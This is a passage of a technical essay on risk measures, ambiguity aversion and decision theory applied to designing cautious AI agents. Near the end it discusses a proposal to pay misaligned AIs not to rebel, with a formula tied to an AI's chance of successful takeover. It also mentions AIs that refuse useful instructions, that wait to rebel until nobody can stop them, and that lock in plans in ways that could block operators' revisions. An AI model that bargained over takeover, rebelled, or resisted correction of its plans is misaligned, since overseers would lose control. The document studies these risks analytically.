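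The harder direction is to find the distributions given only ρ. *Coherent Risk Measures on General Probability Spaces* (Delbaen, 2000) starts from the acceptance set A, and with n outcomes the argument needs only elementary geometry. A cost is then a list of n numbers, or a point in n-dimensional space. A is a convex cone because it contains all blends and positive multiples of its members. It also contains every cost that is zero or less in all outcomes, and it is closed because a small change in a cost changes its risk only slightly.

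If m is slightly below the risk ρ(Z) of a plan Z, then by translation invariance Z − m has risk ρ(Z) − m, which is positive, so Z − m lies outside A. Because A is closed and convex, some flat surface separates it from Z − m. This means there are weights w₁, …, wₙ and a bound b such that every acceptable cost has a weighted sum of at most b, while Z − m has a weighted sum greater than b.

Homogeneity lets us replace b by zero. The zero cost is acceptable, so b cannot be negative. If an acceptable cost had a positive weighted sum, a large enough multiple of it would still be acceptable but have a weighted sum above b, a contradiction. So every acceptable cost has a weighted sum of zero or less, and Z − m has a positive one. By monotonicity, a cost of −1 in one outcome and 0 in the rest is acceptable, so the weight on that outcome cannot be negative. Dividing the weights by their total turns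 them into a probability distribution Q.

For any plan Z′, Z′ − ρ(Z′) is acceptable, so E_Q[Z′] ≤ ρ(Z′). But E_Q[Z] is greater than m, and we can choose m as close to ρ(Z) as we like. The envelope is therefore the set of all distributions under which no plan's expected loss exceeds its risk. Since this set is closed and bounded, the expected loss of Z is exactly ρ(Z) under some distribution in it.

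In the example with CVaR at q = 1/2, let m = 3.4. Subtracting m from the costs gives −2.4, −1.4, −0.4 and 0.6. The worst two average 0.1, so the plan is still unacceptable. The weights 0, 0, 1/2 and 1/2 separate these reduced costs from A. The weighted average of the reduced costs is 0.1, while that of any acceptable cost is at most 0, because the average of any two of its four entries is at most the average of its worst two, which is at most 0.

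*Risk Measures and Upper Probabilities* (Fröhlich and Williamson, 2022) sets out which property each axiom gives the envelope. Monotonicity keeps the weights from being negative, and translation invariance makes them sum to 1. Mean plus standard deviation isn't monotone, so it can give negative weights. Its score for the controller, about 3.62, is the sum of the costs weighted by about −0.09, 0.14, 0.36 and 0.59. These weights sum to 1, but the first is negative, so slightly raising the lowest cost lowers the score. This is why the rule rated a controller with costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4 as better.

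Law invariance makes the envelope symmetric. When all outcomes are equally likely under P, an envelope that contains Q also contains every distribution with the same weights in a different order. The average of all these rearrangements is P, so by convexity P is in the envelope, and the risk of a plan is never below its expected cost. Föllmer and Weber give a stronger result for spaces without atoms, where no single outcome has positive probability: the risk of an uncertain plan is strictly above its expected cost under every law-invariant coherent measure except expected cost itself. The four coherence axioms alone don't guarantee even the weaker result, since an agent that considers only its favourite scenario satisfies them. The axioms therefore come closest to requiring caution when they include law invariance, which is the axiom least suited to an agent with unreliable probabilities.

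Without homogeneity, A is still convex but need not be a cone, and the bound b, which can now be nonzero, becomes the penalty. Föllmer and Weber define this penalty, c(Q), as the highest expected loss under Q of any acceptable plan. A large penalty means the supervisor accepts plans that would do very badly if Q were true, and so cannot be taking Q very seriously. If A is a cone, c(Q) can only be zero or infinite, which brings back the coherent case. Infra-Bayesianism also attaches an offset to each member of its sets.

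#### Infinitely many outcomes

If a model has infinitely many outcomes, the separating weights may not form an ordinary probability distribution. Suppose the outcome is the number of steps before a machine fails. Some "finitely additive" weights give 0 to each number but 1 to the set of all numbers. An agent using them would assign a risk of 0 to losing 1 unit if the machine fails within n steps, however large n is, but a risk of 1 to losing 1 unit no matter when it fails.

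Delbaen excludes such cases with a continuity condition called the Fatou property. If a sequence of costs stays within fixed bounds and converges to Z, the risk of Z must not exceed the lower limit of the risks in the sequence. He proves that this condition holds exactly when ordinary distributions are enough to represent the risk measure, although their expected costs may approach ρ(Z) without reaching it. The prudence axiom in Wang and Zitikis's foundation for CVaR is a stronger version of this condition. Föllmer and Weber report that law-invariant convex measures of bounded costs satisfy the Fatou property on spaces without atoms, so designers who use standard measures usually don't need to check it.

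### The sets behind the familiar measures

The smallest possible envelope contains only P and gives the expected cost. The largest contains every distribution on the list of outcomes, including the one that puts all its weight on the costliest outcome, so it gives the worst case.

For CVaR, the envelope contains every Q whose density ratio to P is at most 1/q, so the adversary can make any outcome at most 1/q times as likely as it is under P. To maximize the expected cost, it raises the probability of the highest-cost outcome to its limit, then the next highest, until the probabilities sum to 1. With q = 1/2, each of the four costs can have a probability of at most 1/2, so the adversary gives 1/2 to each of the two worst. With q = 0.4, the limit is 0.625, so it puts 0.625 on the cost of 4 and the remaining 0.375 on the cost of 3, for a CVaR of 3.625. A quantilizer's distribution over actions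 obeys the same density-ratio limit.

The entropic measure allows every distribution and charges a penalty of KL(Q‖P)/θ. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) is the average under Q of the logarithm of the density ratio. It is zero when Q equals P and grows as Q moves away. To see why this penalty gives the formula (1/θ) log E[exp(θZ)], let Q* be the distribution that multiplies the probability of each outcome by exp(θZ) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Substituting Q* into the definition of the divergence gives, for every Q,

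E_Q[Z] − KL(Q‖P)/θ = (1/θ) log E_P[exp(θZ)] − KL(Q‖Q*)/θ.

The last term is never negative and is zero only when Q = Q*, so the adversary chooses Q*. In the example with θ = 1, Q* puts weights of about 0.03, 0.09, 0.24 and 0.64 on the four costs. The expected cost under these weights is 3.49 and the penalty is 0.44, which leaves 3.05. Putting all the weight on the cost of 4 would be worse for the adversary, because the penalty would be log 4, about 1.39, leaving only 2.61.

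The penalty also explains why the entropic measure is not homogeneous. If every cost is ten times larger, moving probability towards the worst outcome raises the expected cost by ten times as much, but the penalty for moving it stays the same. The adversary then puts nearly all the probability on the cost of 40, and the risk is about 38.6, well over ten times the original 3.05.

Entropic value at risk, which Ahmadi-Javid introduced, replaces the penalty with a limit on KL divergence, so its envelope contains every Q with KL(Q‖P) ≤ log(1/q). The measure is coherent. It is also never lower than CVaR at the same q, because its envelope contains all of CVaR's. Every Q in CVaR's envelope has a density ratio dQ/dP of at most 1/q, so the average of the ratio's logarithm under Q, which is KL(Q‖P), is at most log(1/q).

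| Measure | Distributions allowed | Worst weights on 1, 2, 3, 4 | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | P alone | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Entropic, θ = 1 | all, with penalty KL(Q‖P) | 0.03, 0.09, 0.24, 0.64 | 3.05 |
| CVaR, q = 1/2 | density ratio at most 2 | 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Entropic value at risk, q = 1/2 | KL(Q‖P) at most log 2 | 0.01, 0.04, 0.18, 0.77 | 3.70 |
| Worst case | all, with no penalty | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 4 |

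### Building other measures out of CVaR

When outcomes are equally likely and the measure is law-invariant, the adversary can assign the weights to outcomes in any order, so it always puts the largest weight on the largest loss. Only the sorted list of weights matters, and any such list defines a mixture of CVaRs.

For example, suppose an agent scores a plan by the expected cost of the worse of two independent runs, a measure that Föllmer and Weber attribute to Cherny and Madan. If the possible costs are 1, 2, 3 and 4, all equally likely, the worse of two runs has these costs with probabilities 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, so its expected value is 3.125. The controller's CVaRs at q = 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1 are 4, 3.5, 3 and 2.5. Weighting them by 1/8, 2/8, 3/8 and 2/8 also gives 3.125, and the same weights work for any four equally likely costs.

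Kusuoka (2001), in *On Law Invariant Coherent Risk Measures*, proved the general result for spaces without atoms. A coherent measure with the Fatou property is law-invariant exactly when

ρ(Z) = the supremum, over all m in some set M, of ∫ CVaR_q(Z) m(dq),

where each m is a set of weights on the levels q that add up to 1. The adversary now chooses among mixtures of CVaR. If the measure is also comonotone additive, a single mixture is enough, which is the theorem behind Majumdar and Pavone's recommended family. Researchers also call these mixtures spectral risk measures. An equivalent description is a weighted average of the sorted costs in which worse costs never get less weight, and Fröhlich and Williamson read the weights as a profile of the agent's risk aversion. For law-invariant convex measures, the formula is the same with a penalty subtracted from each mixture.

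Kusuoka also proved that if a law-invariant coherent measure is always at least as large as VaR at level q, it is also always at least as large as CVaR at that level. CVaR is therefore the least cautious choice for a designer who accepts the axioms and wants at least the protection of VaR.

The theorem can fail in small models. Noyan and Rudolf (2015) warn in *Kusuoka representations of coherent risk measures in general probability spaces* that such representations do not always exist when the number of outcomes is finite. Suppose an agent's model of deletion has just two outcomes, disaster with probability 1% and success with probability 99%. No two different costs then have the same distribution, so every measure is law-invariant, even one that counts only the cost of success. That measure is often below the expected cost, so it cannot be a mixture of CVaRs. A designer who relies on law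 invariance to rule out wishful thinking should check that the model has enough outcomes for the axiom to have any effect.

### A fair coin between two losses

CVaR and the entropic measure also share another form:

ρ(Z) = the minimum over m of m + E[ℓ(Z − m)].

As in the deposit problem of Dhaene and colleagues, m is an amount set aside in advance, and the convex function ℓ penalises whatever m does not cover. These measures are called optimized certainty equivalents. Setting ℓ(x) = max(x, 0)/q gives CVaR, and ℓ(x) = (exp(θx) − 1)/θ gives the entropic measure. If ℓ never decreases, the penalty in the dual formula depends only on the density ratios between Q and P. For CVaR, the penalty is zero if the ratios stay at or below 1/q and infinite otherwise, while for the entropic measure it increases gradually.

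The class had no axioms of its own until November 2026, when Blier-Wong, Lauzier and Van Oosten (2026), in *An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents*, supplied three. Under the first two, spreading a loss out around the same mean never lowers its risk, and a sure loss has a risk equal to its amount. The third, Fair-Coin Compensation, is new and concerns two institutions with the same risk measure that must each take on one of two losses, with a coin toss deciding who gets which. Not knowing which loss it will get can add to each institution's risk. The axiom requires that the two can remove this extra risk, at least to within any small margin, by agreeing before the toss that whoever gets a particular one of the losses will pay the other institution a fixed amount. It also requires that no such payment can bring the risk below the average of the two losses' separate risks.

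In one example, the first loss is zero and the second is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2. With CVaR at q = 1/2, a payment of 1/2 removes the extra risk. At q = 1/4, the payment must be 1. If both institutions use the average of these two CVaRs, no single payment removes the extra risk under both, and the institutions are left with a combined extra risk of at least 1/6.

The axiom is therefore quite restrictive. Blier-Wong and colleagues show that the monotone, homogeneous measures in the class are exactly the mixtures of the expected cost with a single CVaR. An equal mixture of expected cost and CVaR at 5% satisfies the axiom, but the worse-of-two-runs measure and most of the family that Majumdar and Pavone recommend do not. Also requiring prudence leaves only CVaR. The entropic measure comes from replacing homogeneity and prudence with the condition that two losses keep their ranking when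 each is mixed with the same third loss by a coin toss.

This seems a weaker reason for an AI agent to use CVaR than for a bank. The axiom is appealing when two parties can pay each other, but an agent choosing between plans has nobody to pay. The minimisation formula is still useful to an agent, because the quantity it minimises is an ordinary expected value, which the agent can estimate from samples while it improves its plan.

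### Taste for safety or doubt about the probabilities

At q = 5%, CVaR lets the adversary make immediate deletion's one-in-a-hundred disaster up to twenty times as likely. The expected cost at a 20% disaster rate is 0.2 × 500 + 0.8 × 1 = 100.8, the same figure as the average of the five worst cases in a hundred. Three designers could arrive at this number for very different reasons:

- Ana is sure that the rate is 1% but cannot tolerate losing the records, so she uses CVaR at 5%.
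- Ben cares only about averages but trusts the company's data so little that he allows for any rate up to 20%.
- Chloe allows for rates up to 2% and, because she also dislikes large losses, uses CVaR at 10%.

All three give immediate deletion a risk of 100.8. Suppose a very large number of further clean-ups then confirm the 1% rate. Ana should still give a risk of 100.8, but Ben should now give 5.99 and Chloe 50.9. An agent that stores only the envelope cannot tell which update is right, because the formula does not record why each distribution is in the set.

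Fröhlich and Williamson call the result "hallucinated ambiguity", because an agent that knows the chances but dislikes risk behaves as if it were unsure of them. They also point out that two separate fields arrived at the same mathematics. For bounded costs, coherent risk measures coincide with the "coherent upper previsions" of Peter Walley, who wanted a guide to rational decisions when evidence does not support precise probabilities. Fröhlich and Williamson take the agreement as a sign that both sets of axioms are well founded. It is at least as much a warning, because the formula fits both dislike of risk and uncertainty about the chances, and so is not evidence for one over the other.

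CVaR with a fixed q is an odd way to model doubt about an estimated distribution. It is law-invariant, meaning that it depends only on the distribution of losses, so it ignores how much data the estimate is based on. A designer who is mainly worried about limited data needs a set of distributions that shrinks as data accumulate.

### Outcomes that the agent has ruled out

If P gives an outcome a probability of zero, CVaR gives it no weight, because twenty times zero is zero. The entropic measure and entropic value at risk also give it no weight, because any Q that gave it a positive probability would have an infinite divergence from P. A worst case over every outcome on the agent's list would count it, but would not count a payroll failure, which isn't on the list.

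Delbaen observes that a regulator and a bank may disagree about probabilities, and argues that the theory only requires them to agree on which events have probability zero. This is a modest requirement when both sides know what a loss on a portfolio looks like. But an AI agent in an unfamiliar computer system may be wrong about which events are possible.

For very small probabilities, however, the choice of measure makes a large difference. Suppose the agent does consider a payroll failure and gives it a probability of one in a million. At q = 5%, CVaR can raise that to at most one in 50,000, while entropic value at risk can raise it to about 26%, because it limits the average logarithm of the density ratio, which allows an enormous ratio on a single rare outcome. So two coherent measures with the same nominal level of caution can give a rare catastrophe negligible or dominant weight. Designers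 who suspect that the agent's list is incomplete can add a catch-all disaster to it, but they have to choose its loss and probability themselves, much as Ebtekar and Cohen did for their agent's prior.

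## Is this kind of caution rational?

The axioms so far have concerned the numbers that a supervisor assigns to losses. Decision theory concerns which patterns of choice are reasonable for an agent. The standard view, which the statistician Leonard Savage argued for in 1954, is that a rational agent acts as if it maximises expected utility under a single probability distribution, where utility measures how much the agent values each outcome. An agent that takes the worst case over a set of distributions generally violates one of Savage's axioms, so either that axiom is too strong or the agent is making a mistake.

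### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg published the best-known challenge to Savage in 1961. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, use a version with an urn of 120 balls. Forty are black, and the other 80 are red or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball, and a person chooses between bets with these payoffs in utility:

| Bet | Black | Red | Yellow |
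|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Red | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Black or yellow | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Red or yellow | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Most people prefer black to red, and prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow". Both times they pick the bet whose chance of winning they know, which is 1/3 for black and 2/3 for "red or yellow". No single distribution P fits both choices. Preferring black to red requires P(black) > P(red). Preferring "red or yellow" to "black or yellow" requires P(red) + P(yellow) > P(black) + P(yellow), so P(red) > P(black).

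Ranking bets by their worst-case expected payoff over a set of distributions does fit the usual choices. Let P(black) be 1/3 and let P(red) be anything from 0 to 2/3. The lowest expected payoffs are then 3.33 for black, 0 for red, 3.33 for "black or yellow" and 6.67 for "red or yellow", so this rule picks black over red and "red or yellow" over "black or yellow". The company's two databases pose the same problem, since the agent measured a 1% disaster rate for one and guessed the rate for the other.

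Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) describe a large experimental literature on such urns. In some experiments, people seek out ambiguity when they face losses, so human intuition is a less reliable guide for an agent that minimises costs than the urn example suggests.

### From choices to risk measures

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin expected utility*, looked for axioms that would allow Ellsberg's choices. In their model an act gives the agent a lottery with known odds in each state of the world, such as each colour of ball. To mix two acts half and half, a fair coin decides in every state which of them pays. They require the agent to rank all acts consistently, without sudden jumps, and to prefer an act that is better in every state. Their other two main axioms are more distinctive:

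- Certainty independence: if the agent prefers f to g, it still prefers f after mixing both, in the same proportion, with an act that gives the same lottery in every state.
- Uncertainty aversion: if the agent is indifferent between f and g, it likes any mixture of them at least as much as either.

The classical independence axiom allows mixing with any act. Gilboa and Schmeidler restrict it because some acts hedge each other. For example, the bets on red and yellow are each worth 0 in the worst case, but choosing between them by coin toss wins with probability 1/3 however many balls are red, so it is worth 3.33.

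They prove that an agent satisfies their axioms exactly when it ranks acts by

the minimum of E_P[u(f)] over all P in C,

where u is a utility function and C is a closed convex set of distributions. This rule is called maxmin expected utility. With cost measured as lost utility, Z = −u(f), the agent minimises the maximum of E_P[Z] over C, so it uses a coherent risk measure whose risk envelope is C.

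In the proof, let I(a) be the value of an act with utilities a. For any constant c, certainty independence gives I(λa + (1 − λ)c) = λI(a) + (1 − λ)c. Setting c = 0 gives positive homogeneity. Applying the equation to 2a and 2c with λ = 1/2 then gives I(a + c) = I(a) + c, which is translation invariance. Uncertainty aversion gives convexity directly when two acts are equally good. Otherwise, we can add a constant to the worse act to make them equally good, apply the axiom, and then subtract the constant times that act's weight in the mixture.

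*Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences* (Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini, 2006) obtains a wider class of preferences by weakening certainty independence. When two acts are each mixed with the same constant act, the agent's ranking of the mixtures may change with the mixing proportions, but not when another constant act replaces the first. The weaker axiom preserves translation invariance but not homogeneity. The agent maximises the minimum over P of E_P[u(f)] + c(P), and the negative of this minimum is a convex risk measure of u(f) with penalty function c.

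| Axiom on preferences | Property of the risk measure | Maxmin | Variational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Monotonicity | yes | yes |
| Weakened certainty independence | Translation invariance | yes | yes |
| Full certainty independence | Positive homogeneity as well | yes | no |
| Uncertainty aversion | Convexity | yes | yes |

Measuring losses in utility weakens two earlier objections to the axioms. The utility function u already includes harm that grows faster than the scale of an operation, so assuming homogeneity no longer leaves that harm out. Convexity also makes sense for choices that the agent can't split, such as whether to delete a file, because a coin toss between two acts averages their utilities in each state. But the agent must judge the toss as a whole. Once the toss has come out in favor of red, the agent holds a bet that it values at 0 and may want to toss again.

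The theorem does not support every use of a coherent measure. When the agent knows the odds, C contains one distribution and the agent maximises expected utility. So Gilboa and Schmeidler defend Ben, who doubted the company's data, but not Ana, who was sure of the 1% rate and used CVaR anyway. Their axioms also do not connect C to evidence. An agent with 10,000 records could have a wider set than one with ten and still satisfy all the axioms. Nehring (2016) complains that when theorists treat dislike of ambiguity as a taste, they tend to overlook the ambiguity itself.

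### The sure-thing principle

Ellsberg's choices violate Savage's sure-thing principle, the axiom that if two plans have the same outcome in some event, that outcome should not affect the choice between them. The bets on black and red both pay 0 on yellow. Raising that payoff to 10 in both bets turns them into bets on "black or yellow" and "red or yellow", and most people then switch. Defenders of the switch answer that the yellow prize matters because people don't know the chance of red but do know the chance of "red or yellow".

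CVaR violates the principle even when the agent knows the probabilities. For example, an agent using CVaR with q = 1/2 might face four equally likely cases. Plan A costs 2 in each of the first two cases, while plan B costs 0 in the first and 3.9 in the second. If neither plan costs anything in the other two cases, the CVaR is 2 for A and 1.95 for B, so the agent picks B. If both plans instead cost 10 in the fourth case, the CVaR is 6 for A and 6.95 for B, so the agent picks A.

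In their critique *The ambiguity aversion literature* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that people who defend Ellsberg's choices must also defend absurd ones. In one example, the agent can pay 3 before the draw to raise its payoff on yellow from 0 to 10. It then learns whether the ball is yellow and, if not, bets on black or red. An agent that uses the set of distributions above and sticks to its plans will pay and then bet on red, which is worth 6.67 − 3 = 3.67. If the price were above 3.33, it would keep its money and bet on black. Its choice of colour therefore depends on a cost it can't recover, even though, once it knows the ball isn't yellow, it faces the same two bets whether or not it paid.

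A cautious agent that reconsiders after each piece of news may abandon its plan, and if it foresees this, it may turn down free information. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think a rational person would find such behavior embarrassing on reflection.

Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two out of Three Ain't Bad*, replies that the critics' objection reflects their own preference, not a requirement of rationality. An agent faces a trade-off because it can have only two of three things: unrestricted attitudes to ambiguity, indifference to past costs and missed payoffs, and a guarantee that it will carry out its plans. An agent that refuses information still values it, but cares more about being able to keep to its plan. Both sides agree that an agent that fails to foresee its own changes of mind is irrational, because it can end up with less in every state than another plan would have given it.

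I think this reply is enough to show that ambiguity aversion is not confused, although designers still have to choose which of the three to give up. The critics Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that Ellsberg's choices arise because people have learned to distrust bets whose odds an opponent could manipulate, and wrongly apply that lesson in a laboratory where nobody is cheating. But an AI agent that reads web pages and emails often does have opponents, since anyone can write text intended to mislead it. When it does, avoiding ambiguous options is a sensible strategy even on the critics' account.

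### A single pessimistic prior

Savage's defenders can also point out that a worst-case agent often makes the same choice as an ordinary one with a gloomy prior, meaning a single distribution that it holds in advance. By the minimax theorem of game theory, if the agent may randomise between its options and C is closed and convex, then

the minimum over plans of the maximum over Q in C of E_Q[Z] = the maximum over Q in C of the minimum over plans of E_Q[Z].

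The Q that achieves the maximum on the right is a least favourable prior. The plan that is best in the worst case is also optimal for an agent whose single prior is this Q. So if a worst-case agent is free to randomise, any one-off choice it makes is consistent with maximising expected utility.

But the least favourable prior changes with the options on offer. If the agent can choose between a sure 3 and the bet on red, it takes the sure 3, as if P(red) were at most 0.3. It also prefers a sure 3 to the bet on yellow, as if P(yellow) were at most 0.3. The two probabilities must add up to 2/3, so no single prior fits both choices. Designers therefore can't get the same caution by building in one pessimistic distribution. For example, a prior that treats red as impossible makes the agent very optimistic about yellow, so it values that bet at 6.67.

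The condition about randomising matters too. Suppose the agent must choose between a bet on red, a bet on yellow and a sure payoff of 1, and cannot randomise. Its worst-case rule picks the sure 1, since each bet could be worth 0. But under every distribution in C at least one of the bets is worth 3.33 or more, so no prior in the set supports this choice. If the agent could toss a fair coin to choose between the bets, it could guarantee an expected payoff of 3.33. A worst-case agent that doesn't consider randomising may therefore be more cautious than its beliefs justify.

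### Caution from a curved utility function

An agent can also be cautious while maximizing expected utility. If each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, the agent prefers a sure sum to a gamble with the same average. Forethought bases its proposal for risk-averse AIs on this idea and recommends u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), where w is the AI's wealth. This utility function gives the same choices as the entropic measure with θ = α.

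The entropic measure fits both accounts of caution because it is also a worst case with a Kullback–Leibler penalty. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, Strzalecki (2008) shows that we therefore cannot tell from an agent's bets on events alone whether it distrusts its probabilities or dislikes risk. Bets with known odds can separate the two. Suppose a win is worth 10 and the agent's best guess about an urn is that half its balls are red. An agent that distrusts this guess, with θ = 0.1, values a bet on red at 3.80, but it values the same bet at 5 if it knows that exactly half are red. An agent whose caution comes only from the shape of its utility function values the two bets equally.

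Forethought's choice of utility function follows from translation invariance, which is also one of the risk-measure axioms. An agent with this property makes the same choices however rich it is, and only agents with this kind of utility function, or a linear one, have it. A cautious agent that satisfies both translation invariance and Savage's axioms therefore has to use the entropic measure. Forethought considers the property a safety feature because a misaligned AI would not become bolder as it accumulated money.

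The formula for the smallest payment that keeps such an AI from rebelling is

x = (1/α) · ln(p/(p − s)),

where p is the AI's probability of receiving the payment if it cooperates and s is its probability of a successful takeover. At α = 0.01 and s = 50%, raising p from 51% to 90% cuts the payment from about $393 to about $81. More risk aversion is not always better. Forethought compares the 51% chance of $394 with a 99% chance of stealing $10. At α = 0.01 the AI cooperates, but at α = 0.1 it would steal. With α as low as 0.000001, the AI is nearly neutral about gambles of around $1,000, and the payment rises to about $3.94 million.

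The same curve makes an agent extremely sensitive to rare disasters. In Forethought's example, an AI with α = 0.01 that likes blue paperclips and dislikes red ones would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. Forethought warns that an AI with this attitude to human welfare might refuse useful instructions, or even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a tiny risk of something worse. It therefore advises against giving a welfare-maximising AI this kind of risk aversion.

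Another objection, from a reader, is that risk-averse AIs would never attempt the early, failed rebellions that could serve as warning shots, and would rebel only once nobody could stop them. Forethought replied that paying an AI to reveal its misalignment would provide a similar warning without the damage, which is plausible if people believe the AI's confession. It is also hard to pay an AI for work that people cannot check, so Forethought suggests promising to pay later, when they can. The whole proposal depends on AIs that learned risk aversion from small gambles remaining risk-averse when they have a chance at world domination, and nobody can safely test that in advance.

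When another reader asked about quantilizers, Forethought pointed out that its own kind of risk aversion is compatible with maximising expected utility, and called how to train a quantilizer an open problem. This is a practical advantage for Forethought's approach, but the two also address different risks. A quantilizer stays close to trusted behaviour in case its proxy reward is wrong, while Forethought's approach gives the agent a curved utility function, which makes it easier to bargain with if it has the wrong goal.

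Curving the utility function doesn't make an agent prefer the known odds in Ellsberg's urn. If its single prior gives red and black a probability of 1/3 each, it is indifferent between betting on them whatever the shape of u. It also treats the company's two databases alike in a one-off choice. Defenders of expected utility can fairly reply that such an agent would put more effort into investigating the second database before deleting it, because a probability based on a guess is more likely to change, but this helps only when the agent has time to investigate.

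### Giving more weight to bad outcomes

Ana still needs a defence. The philosopher Lara Buchak offers one in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), which argues that a rational agent may decide for itself how much the worse outcomes of a gamble should count. List the utilities from worst to best, u₁ to uₙ, and let pᵢ be the probability of getting at least uᵢ. The risk-weighted expected utility is

u₁ + r(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + … + r(pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

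The agent starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of its probability. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an improvement with a 50% chance counts for a quarter of its size.

Rethink Priorities gives the example of Nate and Kate, who both like restaurant A more than twice as much as restaurant B but have only a 50% chance of getting a table at A. Nate tries A and Kate books B, although they have the same utilities and probabilities. Suppose A is worth 2.5, B is worth 1 and missing dinner is worth 0. If Nate's risk function is r(p) = p, trying A scores 1.25, so he is right to try it. If Kate's is r(p) = p², trying A scores only 0.625, so she is right to book B.

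Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility is closely related to the distortion risk measures that Majumdar and Pavone recommend for robots. If Z is lost utility and r is convex, the risk-weighted utility is the negative of a mixture of CVaRs. Setting r(p) = max(0, (p − 1 + q)/q) gives CVaR at level q, and setting r(p) = p² gives the expected loss in the worse of two independent runs. An argument for Buchak's theory is therefore also an argument for these measures.

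The theory's main evidence is a pair of choices that Maurice Allais described in 1953. Rethink Priorities gives these figures:

| Bet | Chance of $0 | Chance of $1 million | Chance of $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| B | 1% | 89% | 10% |
| C | 89% | 11% | 0 |
| D | 90% | 0 | 10% |

In the Allais paradox, bet A pays $1m for certain, while B pays $5m with probability 0.10, $1m with probability 0.89, and otherwise nothing. Bet C pays $1m with probability 0.11 and D pays $5m with probability 0.10, and both otherwise pay nothing. Most people prefer A to B and D to C. No utility function fits both choices, because preferring A means that 0.11u($1m) is greater than 0.01u($0) + 0.10u($5m), and preferring D means the opposite. A distortion measure can fit both, such as one that puts a quarter of the weight on a bet's average payoff and three quarters on the average of its worst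 5% of cases. In millions of dollars, A then scores 1 against about 0.95 for B, and D scores 0.125 against about 0.03 for C.

Forethought rejects this family of theories because it violates the axioms of expected utility, which leaves an agent open to money pumps, or sequences of trades that it accepts one by one but that make it worse off overall. Forethought also worries about repeated gambles. An agent that uses CVaR at q = 50% refuses a coin flip that loses 1 or gains 2, because the flip has a risk of 1, but accepts a bundle of a hundred independent flips, which has a risk of about −38. If a hundred copies of the agent were each offered one flip, each would refuse, even though they would all want the group to accept. They might agree to act as if they were risk-neutral. An agent that uses the entropic measure avoids this conflict because the risks of independent gambles add up. At θ =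 1, one flip has a risk of about 0.36 and a hundred flips have a risk of about 36, so the agent refuses both.

But the hundred flips have less than one chance in a thousand of losing money overall, so refusing them seems worse than changing one's mind about them. The entropic agent is more consistent, and a designer who mainly fears that an AI will reason its way out of caution has grounds to prefer that agent. For ordinary work with many small, independent risks, the CVaR agent behaves more sensibly.

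### Whose attitude to risk?

If Nate and Kate are both rational, an assistant that books dinner for them can't find the right attitude to risk by reasoning alone. In their Rethink Priorities report, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán describe two ways to choose one. A proxy agent represents its user and should copy the user's attitude, so it would queue for Nate and book for Kate. An off-the-shelf tool exists to produce good outcomes, and its developers should fix its attitude or keep it within narrow limits. They compare AI agents with human ones, such as a personal assistant, who works out the terms of the job with the client, and a lawyer, who also has to follow the standards of the profession.

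The proxy model suits decisions whose consequences fall on the user. It also fits the evidence that people rarely maximise expected utility, since an assistant that did so would often make choices its user disliked. But Rethink Priorities warns that an agent matched to a reckless user may endanger other people, and that it may be unclear who is accountable for the harm.

Forethought's proposal leaves this question open because it concerns an AI's attitude to risking its own money and computing power. Forethought compares such an AI to a hedge-fund trader who is careful with personal savings but has a bonus that encourages bolder bets with the fund's money. A risk-averse AI could therefore take as much risk with the company's records as its employer paid it to take.

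The company may reasonably decide how much risk to take with its own records, but the employees whose wages depend on the old database have not agreed to any risk. A developer could let the company choose q up to a set limit. In the database example, the agent deletes everything at once only when q is above roughly 68%, so with a limit of 50% it would make the backup or leave the database alone, however impatient its user was.

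## Can the agent stay consistent as it learns and acts over time?

A limit on q determines how cautious an agent is in a single choice, but an agent that works for days applies its risk measure again each time it learns something, and the later results can contradict the earlier ones. Majumdar and Pavone show this with CVaR at q = 2/3. Tomorrow the agent will be in state A or state B, each with probability 1/2. In B the cost is 0, and in A it is 10, −10 or −10, all equally likely. The worst two thirds of cases in A have costs of 10 and −10, which average 0, so the CVaR is 0 in both states. Today, the possible costs are 10 with probability 1/6, 0 with probability 1/2 and −10 with probability 1/3. The worst two thirds are the cases with costs of 10 or 0, so the CVaR is (10/6)/(2/3) = 2.5. An agent that accepts only plans with a risk of zero or less therefore rejects this plan today, even though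 it would accept the plan tomorrow in either state.

The answers differ because the adversary faces different limits on the two days. CVaR at 2/3 lets it make any outcome up to 1.5 times as likely. Today it raises the probability of B to 3/4 and the probability of a cost of 10 to 1/4. That leaves no probability for −10, so within state A a cost of 10 becomes certain. Tomorrow the limit of 1.5 applies to the probabilities conditional on A, so the adversary can raise the probability of a cost of 10 only from 1/3 to 1/2.

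Time consistency rules this out. Let ρ₀ be the risk today and ρ₁ the risk tomorrow, given what the agent will know by then. The condition is that

if ρ₁(Z) ≤ ρ₁(Z′) in every state that can arise tomorrow, then ρ₀(Z) ≤ ρ₀(Z′).

CVaR fails it when Z is the plan above and Z′ is a sure cost of 0.

The failure also affects what the agent does. Suppose that in state A it can accept a sure loss of 1 instead of taking the gamble. Today, a plan to accept the loss has a CVaR of 0.75 and a plan to gamble has a CVaR of 2.5, so the agent plans to accept the loss. Once it is in A, the gamble has a CVaR of 0 and the sure loss has a CVaR of 1, so it gambles. An agent that foresaw this would accept an extra loss of up to 1.75 today for a lock that stopped it from gambling tomorrow. The lock is harmless in this example, but people usually want to be able to revise an AI agent's plans, and a lock that stops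 the agent from changing its plan might also stop its operators from changing it.

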